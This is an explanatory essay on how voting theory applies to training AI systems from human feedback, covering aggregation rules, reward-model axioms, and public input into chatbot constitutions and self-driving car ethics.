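If annotators shared one scale of quality and differed only by random error, the Borda count and majority voting would rank the outputs identically, so the choice of rule matters only when the disagreement is genuine. B is then a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable outputs over those backed by a narrower majority. They also report the standard criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists, among the known faults that training inherits from the Borda count, that it can pass over a Condorcet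 winner.

The second stage of training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores but penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets how much scores count, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If A, B and C were equally likely at first and β is 1, the model will produce B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. If β is 10, it will produce B 95 per cent of the time and A 5 per cent.

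### Merging the labels

Many developers simplify their data before training. If several annotators have compared the same two outputs, the developer keeps the majority's verdict and discards the rest as noise. In the example, A then counts as always beating B and C, and B as always beating C. The average win rates become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so training now favours A. (The developer also has to penalize large scores, because such one-sided data would otherwise push the scores apart without limit.) Halpern and colleagues identify the result as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win.

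The engineer who merged the labels may have meant only to remove errors, but merging them made A win instead of B, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

Collecting a single label for each pair has a similar effect. Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a proof that training satisfies Condorcet consistency if one evaluator labels each comparison. But that one label then counts as the majority view, even if most annotators would disagree with it. If we pick one of the five annotators at random to compare A with B, there is a 40 per cent chance of getting one of the two who prefer B.

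According to *Differential Voting* (2026), the choice of loss, the formula that penalizes wrong predictions, also determines which aggregation principle the training applies. The paper constructs losses that correspond to other classical voting rules.

In all this work, theorists use axioms differently from May and Young, who began with conditions and looked for the rule that satisfies them. Here, developers had already adopted the rule as a way to estimate quality. The theorem shows that it is also a voting rule, so researchers can apply what they know about the Borda count to a method already in use. Identifying the rule is valuable because people cannot argue about whether it is fair until they know what it is. The theorem does not settle whether training should favour A or B, and supporters of the Borda count and of Condorcet consistency can repeat the arguments they have about elections.

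### Four versions of one answer

One known weakness of the Borda count is that near-copies of an option can change the winner. In the example, C comes directly below B in all five rankings, so C could be a clumsier paraphrase of B. B would then lead A only because it beats an inferior copy of itself.

If annotators can't tell two paraphrases apart, they may split evenly between them. Copies can still matter, for example when the data contain several equally good versions of A, along with B and C.

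| Versions of A | Average win rate of each version of A | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.520 |

With four versions of A, training favours A. B led because it beat C unanimously, and each copy of A reduces C's share of the outputs. B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the outputs in the data. That share depends on how the developer generated the outputs, not on what the annotators want. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so copies could easily change which answer training favours.

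In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose an axiom to exclude this, which requires that adding an output very similar to an existing one barely change any of the scores. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training violates the axiom. They repair the training method by weighting each output by the share of all possible outputs that are closer to it than to any other output in the data.

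In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, three outputs are at three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third output and its copy share the remaining 0.42. They prove that training with these weights satisfies the axiom, assuming that annotators' opinions change gradually as outputs change and that annotators compare every pair enough times.

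Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated all the annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance at first, but to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave similar scores both times. The researchers say the study does not show how often copies cause problems in practice.

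The repair also depends on a measure of similarity, which the theorem takes as given. As with the blue and purple cars, somebody has to decide which options are alike. Two pieces of medical advice can differ by only the word "not", and a repair that treated them as near-copies would be worse than none.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If training can give each output any score, Bradley–Terry training satisfies the Pareto principle, because an output that everyone prefers to another also has the higher average win rate. But a useful reward model has to score outputs that no annotator has seen, so it computes scores from an output's features. The simplest reward model, a linear one, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

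*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting linear reward function can rank one output above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry training and a wide range of other losses.

This example has five annotators and four outputs. Three annotators value detail and warmth equally. The other two want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. The table gives each output's detail and warmth relative to output R.

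| Output | Detail | Warmth | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.51 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

All five annotators prefer S to R because S has slightly less detail and slightly more warmth. They split three to two on every other pair. The best-fitting linear reward multiplies detail by about 0.27 and warmth by about −0.03, so it scores R higher than S.

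Warmth has a negative weight even though nobody dislikes it. This is because P and Q both beat R by three to two, although P has twice as much detail as Q. A positive weight on detail therefore makes P's score too high, and a negative weight on warmth improves the fit by lowering it. The comparison between R and S has little influence on the weights because the two outputs are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order hardly affects the fit.

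A linear reward could have ranked these outputs correctly. If the reward is the sum of detail and warmth, as it is for three of the annotators, S ranks above R and the ranking matches every majority preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a linear reward could also have produced the majority ranking in the original counterexample, but training did not return it.

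A more complex reward model does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width and parameters within certain limits. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks, including transformers, the type used in current language models.

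These proofs show that bad cases exist, and the cases become more elaborate as the reward model grows. For polynomials of degree 10, the counterexample requires 112 carefully placed outputs. The theorem does not imply that such arrangements are common in real data.

A large group of annotators will also rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy reply that the "voters" can be principles. Some developers judge outputs by a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one output can easily be better than another by all three. The theorem implies that training could still give the better output the lower score.

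### How much people care

Like majority votes, comparisons of outputs reveal little about how strongly people prefer one output to another. Suppose three annotators each value A 1 unit more than B, while two others each value B 10 units more than A. B then has the greater total value by 17 units. If the three had the 10-unit preferences and the two had the 1-unit preferences, A would lead by 28 units. Annotators who always choose the output they value more would give the same answers in both cases.

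Under the Bradley–Terry formula, choices contain some information about intensity, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. But the effect soon levels off. Raising the difference in value from 0 to 1 increases the chance of choosing the better output from 50 to 73 per cent, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases the chance only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with just two annotators, two outputs and unlimited comparisons, any method's estimate of how much the annotators value the outputs on average can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

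Computer scientists use a measure called distortion to describe how much welfare a rule might lose. They consider every way people might value the outputs, given the comparisons they made, and find the case in which the rule does worst. A distortion of 5 means that the rule might deliver only a fifth of the achievable welfare.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in 2025. Each annotator values outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and a number η measures how reliably annotators choose the output they value more. When η is large, Bradley–Terry training without the penalty for changing the language model has a distortion of at least about η and at most a constant multiple of η². If each annotator makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

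The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more reliable, because their mistakes help show how close two outputs are in value. If annotators never make mistakes, their choices show only which output they prefer. These bounds describe worst cases in a model of choice and do not measure how much welfare an actual AI system loses.

Asking annotators more questions can help. Suppose one output is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that one comparison from each annotator isn't enough to apply a standard that values equality, but two are, under certain assumptions about people's preferences. Other researchers have proposed asking annotators for the best of three outputs or recording how long they take to decide.

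### Training without a single score

If the annotators' preferences form a cycle, like those of the library trustees, any ranking by score has to overrule some majority. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. The theorem is about a mathematical model of preferences, so it doesn't show that real annotators produce cycles this often.

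Nash learning from human feedback uses comparisons between outputs instead of scores. It is based on a hypothetical contest in which two language models each produce an output and a random annotator picks the better one. The goal is to find a model that wins at least half the time against any rival. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this game, after John Nash, who also proposed the bargaining solution.

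Among A, B and C, the rule produces A every time, because A beats both alternatives. If the outputs form a cycle like the three libraries, it produces each a third of the time. Voting theorists already knew this rule as maximal lotteries. Exact copies of an output don't affect the mixture, but Halpern and colleagues note that even very close copies can change it.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning's distortion is at most about η/2, so no rule that uses one comparison per annotator has a better guarantee when η is large. This holds even when developers penalize the language model for changing too much, as long as the trained model is compared only with models that have changed no more than it has. The proofs assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that training finds the exact equilibrium. With real language models, developers can only approximate the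 equilibrium, which they do by having a model compete against versions of itself.

The guarantee can also hold in cases where the result is bad. If two of the five annotators badly need B, Nash learning still produces A every time.

### Enforcing the axioms

Other researchers keep the scores and try to make them satisfy the axioms. Ge and colleagues adapted the Copeland rule to linear rewards. Their method fills the ranking one place at a time, giving each place to the remaining output with the most head-to-head victories, but skipping any output that no linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. They prove that this satisfies the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow every majority preference when some ranking can. But they assume that, for each annotator, some linear reward could reproduce that annotator's ranking.

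Hollender and Kraiczy keep standard training and change the data instead. They describe each comparison by the difference between the two outputs' features. If these differences all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, the best-fitting linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference, as long as at least two annotators have different priorities. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but they may have to reweight their data or collect more to balance the directions. Hollender and Kraiczy did not test this on real data.

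The reward can still go against majority preferences under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators have one set of priorities and 49 per cent have another. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group completely, and to switch completely to the second group if 2 per cent of annotators change sides. In many applications a compromise would be better.

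In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a separate correction to each output's linear score and compute the smallest total correction that makes the scores satisfy the axioms. They make no assumptions about the annotators or how the developer collected the comparisons. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of them but never a unanimous one.

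The corrections apply only to outputs in the data, so a new output's score is just the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed another version that also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested the linear part on human rankings from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each of 500 questions, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model.

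| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with a linear reward | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

This is the best evidence so far that failures of the Pareto principle also occur with real preferences, and that a different method can make them rarer. The researchers calculated the percentages on the same comparisons they used to fit the rewards, so the percentages are not evidence of how well either method would do with new statements. A language model trained on the better reward might not behave better, since Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward's good properties may not carry over to the model.

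It is hard to think of any reason to reverse a unanimous preference. But supporters of the Borda count expect it to overrule some majorities, as it does when it elects B, so they would not see every reversal in the second column as an error.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from each person's preferences instead of pooled comparisons. It assumes that these preferences are known and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. A short list of numbers, which the paper calls the model's impact, then contains everything about the model that affects anyone's welfare. A developer can use this list to look for the model with the greatest total welfare, or for the one with the greatest total among models that don't harm any person or group by more than a set amount.

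They also describe rules that nobody can manipulate by exaggerating. One is to let people vote on each choice the system will face, and another is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. They cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to justify weighted sums, so the objections to the theorem's conditions apply here too.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their methods to real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language model outputs and trolley problems, in which someone must choose who will be saved. The data can show who gains and who loses under each method, but the developer still has to decide how much harm to one group is acceptable for a larger total.

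## Whether axioms can select values for AI systems

A developer who trains a model on conflicting judgements is already using a voting rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from this point in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, an early case for using social choice in AI development. They argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, for reasons they can state. Axioms help because each one makes a moral assumption explicit, so people can accept or dispute it.

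### Twenty-three people and three winners

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. We can imagine them ranking three ways for a chatbot to answer a controversial question.

| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the head-to-head votes, which form a cycle because 12 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

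The developer can use axioms to see what she would give up under each rule. With the Borda count, adding near-copies of an answer can change the winner. With instant runoff, an option can lose because somebody ranked it higher, as in Tideman's example. Ranked pairs always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so it must violate reinforcement.

Conitzer and colleagues predict that choosing a rule deliberately will make the system fairer, make feedback on questions of fact more accurate, and lead to wider acceptance. The gain in accuracy is possible only where there is a correct answer.

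### Testing what a system does

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing an AI system's behaviour directly. It treats the system as a voting rule that takes a request and the stated preferences of the people it affects, and returns an output. In its example, a chatbot helps school pupils find university courses. The stakeholders are education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions that each want the chatbot to promote them.

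The participation axiom requires that nobody gets a worse output by stating their preferences than by staying silent. A tester can remove one stakeholder's preferences at a time and count how often that stakeholder would have been better off saying nothing. To test the Pareto principle, the tester can compare the chatbot's answer with the answer it gives without any stakeholder's preferences. If all the stakeholders prefer the second answer, including their preferences made the answer worse for all of them.

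These tests would be useful because a reward model can satisfy an axiom that the finished language model violates. But Bachmann and colleagues have not run them, and they say researchers still need to develop benchmarks. A system can also pass some of the tests too easily. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a chatbot that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity, because it treats all stakeholders alike, and participation, because nobody's preferences make any difference.

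The other paper, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* by Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), addresses which outputs society should permit and leaves the choice among the permitted ones for later. People report how much they like each output and whether they find it acceptable. The paper gives three reasons to exclude an output: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better output is available.

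Suppose ten people judge four replies. Seven find reply D acceptable, while the other three reject it and rank it last. D passes a majority threshold, but a rule for protecting minorities lets the three block it. Under this rule, a group can block a reply that none of its members accepts if the group's percentage of the population plus the percentage of replies that all its members prefer to that reply is more than 100. Here the total is 30 plus 75, or 105. If only two people had objected, the total would have been 95 and D would have passed.

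Dong and colleagues applied these rules to 319 sets of four AI-written replies to ethical prompts. In 50 sets, the majority threshold permitted a reply that the minority rule would block. In 52 sets, the minority rule permitted a reply that fewer than half the annotators accepted. A third rule, which makes a group's power to block a reply depend on how many people accept that reply, avoided both problems.

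Somebody still has to set the threshold and write the list of replies. According to the paper, the threshold could reasonably be 40 per cent in one setting and 90 per cent in another. If a developer adds four replies that the two objectors prefer to D, the objectors' total rises from 95 to 107.5 and they can block D, although nobody has changed their mind about D.

### Who gets a say

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single aggregate view for an AI system to learn. In his terms, designers have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Axioms such as anonymity and reinforcement mostly concern aggregation.

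Baum's example is a self-driving car that can travel fast or save energy. He cites a study in which the energy a car used per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming. If the car learns from its passengers, they have standing but the people who suffer the environmental harm do not. Children are another difficult case, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Future generations may vastly outnumber everyone alive, and people today tend to give their interests less weight. Baum also considers animals, violent criminals and AI systems themselves.

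Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could represent small children and animals, but then someone has to choose the representatives. Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholder" for everyone a system affects and leave open how to identify them. Designers can't leave the AI system to decide whom to include. Baum points out that a vote on who may vote needs an electorate, and that in many countries women gained the vote only when men voted to give it to them.

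Baum considers three reasons to let society decide an AI system's values. People may deserve a say in what affects them, designers may want to avoid moral questions, or a crowd may give better answers than an individual. The second reason fails because designers have to answer moral questions before they can consult anyone. The third needs a standard for better answers that doesn't come from the crowd. He thinks the first is weak too, since designers impose their views when they set up the process.

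This last step goes too far, because having to make some of the decisions doesn't entitle a designer to make all of them. If she decides that pedestrians and passengers should both have a say on a vehicle's speed, she has made a moral choice, but she has left more to other people than if she had set the speed herself.

### Preferences, slogans and reasons

After deciding whom to ask, a developer has to decide what to ask them for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are the wrong basic input. A record of what someone chose doesn't distinguish what they value from a habit, a passing fashion or an addiction. Suppose everyone picks an endless video feed over a shorter one and later regrets it. A rule that satisfies the Pareto principle will rank the endless feed higher if it takes those choices as input.

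Preferences also leave out reasons. One person may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on speech that threatens people's dignity. They could answer each other's arguments, but a model that contains only preferences represents only their opposite rankings.

Edelman and colleagues are almost as critical of principles written in plain text. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without giving the answers. People asked for their values may also reply with political slogans, which can express a considered position or just show which side they are on.

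One proposed alternative is to use interviews that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. Participants consider, for example, how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. A language model conducts the interview and asks participants what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive.

This gives a developer more to work with than a ranking, but it isn't neutral. One version of the approach counts something as a value only if it is part of living well and not merely a means to something else, so it would exclude "acquiring wealth". Someone who believes that abortion is wrong may feel that a question about what to pay attention to leaves out her main point. Deciding what counts as a value is another choice of informational basis, and people whose answers it excludes may reasonably object. Edelman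 and colleagues acknowledge that such work is still mostly theoretical.

### What to leave out of the vote

Perhaps some questions should not depend on counting views. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that theorists need to find fair principles for AI, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than identify the true moral principles. He explores three ways to do this. One is to look for what different moral traditions already share, such as support for human rights. Another is to ask, as Rawls did, what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. The third is social choice.

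Only the third adds up people's actual views, so Gabriel leaves room for principles that no vote could override. This resembles Tabarrok's reply to Caplan that we should remove murder from the list of options before we vote. There is also a practical reason for such limits. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could change an AI system's values by changing the society it learns from, even through genocide; a system that simply followed the survivors' views would reward the killers.

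Gabriel's idea has been influential. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes up his view that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation. In a 2025 article, he and Geoff Keeling present alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. Halpern and colleagues' survey also describes the task as finding fair principles for including people's different values.

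But people disagree about fairness too, as Harsanyi and Rawls did. Gabriel's approach is still better than looking for the true morality, because people who will never agree about abortion may agree that a chatbot shouldn't lie to either side about it.

A developer must also decide whether to combine the views she collects into a single answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eight language models, most of them from 2024, on 14 choices between two patients. About 17 per cent of the human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models' answers. A model that almost always gives the majority's answer hides that many people disagree. An AI system that gives advice could explain both sides, but a hospital with one kidney has to choose a patient.

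### A car that learns from 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used answers from 1.3 million visitors to build a system that could make such decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) quotes them as wanting to automate ethical decisions even without "ground-truth principles".

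The system estimates how much weight each participant gives to features such as a victim's age, then averages the weights over all participants. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), a car would multiply each feature of an option by its average weight, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues also developed a theory to justify the voting step. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Under their statistical model, some option always swap-dominates all the others, and rules as different as the Borda count and the Copeland rule elect it. The choice between those rules therefore hardly matters here, and the researchers and the website's designers made the important choices before the voting step.

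- The question: the website asked who should die in a crash. It did not ask how fast cars should drive, or whether a town should allow them at all, although those decisions probably affect more people.
- The participants: anyone who visited the website could take part. People who never heard of it had no say, even if they live where the cars will drive.
- The features: *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) describes twenty characters who differ in gender, age, social status, fitness and species. Once social status is in the data, a car can learn to prefer an executive to a homeless person.
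- The answers: participants saw 13 dilemmas in a typical session and had to choose one of two outcomes in each. They could not give a reason or ask the car to choose at random.
- The model of judgement: the researchers assumed that people add up weighted features. Someone who thinks a car must never swerve into a bystander, however many passengers it would save, doesn't fit this model.
- The weight of each person: every participant counted equally, whether or not they would ever be near such a car.

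The website's characters do not differ in race or ethnicity. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving these out is an ethical choice. The choice is surely right, because a car should not protect people of one race over another even if most participants want it to. But much the same reason supports leaving out social status.

Averaging is also a moral choice. Suppose participants have equally strong preferences, but 60 per cent want the car to favour the young and 40 per cent want it to favour the old. The average favours the young, so the car saves the younger person in every crash where only age differs, and the minority never gets its way. If the car instead followed the preference of a randomly chosen participant each time, the minority would get its way in 40 per cent of such crashes.

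Dong and colleagues returned to these data in 2026, using weights that an earlier model had estimated for 137 participants. From the weights, they inferred which policies each person would accept. They compared 100 general policies at a time, and in all 60 tests at least one policy was acceptable to everyone by this measure. The result would be more useful to a car maker if the participants had said themselves what they would accept.

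### A constitution from the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic tried asking people for principles instead of verdicts. Its training method, constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model uses the principles to revise its answers and to judge which of two answers is better. These judgements then train a reward model.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 American adults write short statements about how an AI system should behave and vote on one another's statements. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then selected statements by their votes, grouped them and rewrote them as principles by hand, and trained and evaluated a model.

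This process has an advantage over the Moral Machine system because anyone can read the principles and argue about them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar point about constitutional AI in general, comparing it with training that relies on crowdworkers' unexplained choices. But the researchers still had to make moral choices at every stage, beginning with the decision to consult only Americans about a model that people in other countries might use.

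Huang and colleagues also needed a rule for selecting statements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the result also depends on how support is spread across groups. Polis, the online platform they used, sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and its consensus score multiplies the levels of agreement in the groups. With two groups of equal size, a statement that 65 per cent of each group supports scores 0.42. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 40 per cent in the other scores 0.36, although the same number of people support it. This is a reasonable way to avoid divisive principles, but it makes it harder for a group to get protection that it badly wants and others oppose.

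Merging similar statements can change how much they count. Suppose a constitution has ten principles, three of which are versions of "be honest", and training picks one at random each time. It will pick honesty 30 per cent of the time. If an editor merges the three, honesty becomes one of eight principles, and training will pick it 12.5 per cent of the time. Rewriting statements also involves judgement. Edelman and colleagues think that one of the public's statements, that the AI should be fun, cannot be applied meaningfully across different situations and people.

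*Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model trained on the public constitution performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own. This suggests that consulting the public need not make a model worse, but good test results aren't evidence that the selection was fair. According to *C3AI*, researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A principle could therefore win the vote and have little effect on the model.

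Bachmann and colleagues observe that the process had no formal guarantees, and suggest treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners. Theorists have studied axioms for such elections, including proportionality. If there are ten places and a fifth of the voters agree on what they want, proportionality gives them about two. Without it, a majority could take all ten.

Proportionality suits a parliament better than a model's constitution. Members of parliament can disagree and then vote, but a model has to act on all its principles. Under proportionality, two groups could each get a principle included that contradicts the other's. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates constitutions as wholes, using generality, clarity and coherence from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and fairness and consensus from Rawls. A developer who wants both proportionality and coherence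 may have to give up some of one to get the other.

### Letting people choose the axioms

If a developer shouldn't impose her own axioms, perhaps the people affected could choose them. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Ben Abramowitz and Nicholas Mattei examine this idea formally. They define a decision as a situation, a rule and the outcome the rule produces, and an axiom as any condition that some decisions meet and others don't. A person accepts a decision if it meets her axiom. Some axioms concern only whether the outcome suits the situation, while others concern the rule.

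For example, suppose an AI system receives a medical question from either an adult or a child, and it can answer or refuse. Olga wants it to answer adults and refuse children. Pavel wants it to follow a rule of answering everyone, and Rosa wants it to follow a rule of refusing everyone. Pavel and Rosa each object to any decision made under a different rule, even if their own rule would have led to the same decision.

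| Rule | Who accepts the decision for an adult | Who accepts the decision for a child |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | Olga and Pavel | Pavel |
| Refuse everyone | Rosa | Olga and Rosa |
| Answer adults, refuse children | Olga | Olga |
| Answer children, refuse adults | Nobody | Nobody |

Suppose we try to satisfy as many people as possible with each decision. For an adult, the best choice is to answer under the first rule, which two people accept. For a child, the best choice is to refuse under the second rule, which two people also accept. But a system that does both follows the third rule, which only Olga accepts. Answering everyone would be better, because two people would accept the decisions about adults and one would accept the decisions about children.

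We could tell Pavel that the system answered the adult because it answers everyone, but that would be false, since it would have refused a child. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception, and Pavel might not notice it if he saw only one answer. The problem does not arise if everyone cares only about outcomes or everyone cares only about rules. They show that in those cases some single rule always produces the most widely accepted decisions.

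Choosing an AI system's values to satisfy the largest number of people relies on a moral principle. It gives everyone's axiom equal weight, however strongly they hold it. People will reject this principle if they think a few axioms, such as a ban on deceiving children, should prevail no matter how many people disagree.

### Each rule elects itself

People can also dispute any rule for combining their axioms, so the regress about voting on how to vote returns. Another vote may achieve little. Suppose the 23 voters vote on whether to use the Borda count, instant runoff or ranked pairs. If each person ranks the rules by how much they like the winner each rule would produce, the vote on rules has the same pattern of preferences as the original vote.

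| Rule for choosing the rule | Option it favours | Rule that elects this option |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C | Borda count |
| Instant runoff | A | Instant runoff |
| Ranked pairs | B | Ranked pairs |

A vote under each rule therefore selects that same rule, and a third vote would have the same result. Requiring unanimity would not help much, because until everyone agreed, the developer would presumably keep the rule she had already built in.

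The example depends on people knowing the ballots and caring only about who wins, so they may still agree on a rule if they choose it before seeing the ballots. Some axioms are much less controversial than others. Few people would accept a rule that always follows the same annotator, so a group can exclude many rules without first agreeing how to choose between the Borda count and its rivals.

A more practical reply is that we don't need an undisputed starting point if people can change the procedure later. Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could settle questions such as how much weight each group should have. Somebody has to appoint the first council, but its members could then revise how to appoint the next one. Edelman and colleagues would count a new value as an improvement if, for instance, it corrects an error or omission in an old one.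 They also want people to be able to renegotiate such matters quickly. A developer could do this by publishing her aggregation rule, hearing objections and setting a date to reconsider it.

This is a good answer to the regress, because a procedure can be reasonable to use for now without being the right one. But it works only if the people the first procedure treats badly have some way to change it. Swiss male voters refused women the vote in 1959, and women had to wait until male voters agreed in 1971. If an AI company can ignore every objection to its rule, people outside the company are in much the same position as Swiss women were between those votes.

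The reply also works better for decisions that can be reversed. A developer can retrain a chatbot if people dislike how it answers political questions, but she can't help a patient who has died because a provisional rule gave the kidney to someone else. When a decision can't be reversed, people should have a chance to contest the rule before anyone uses it.
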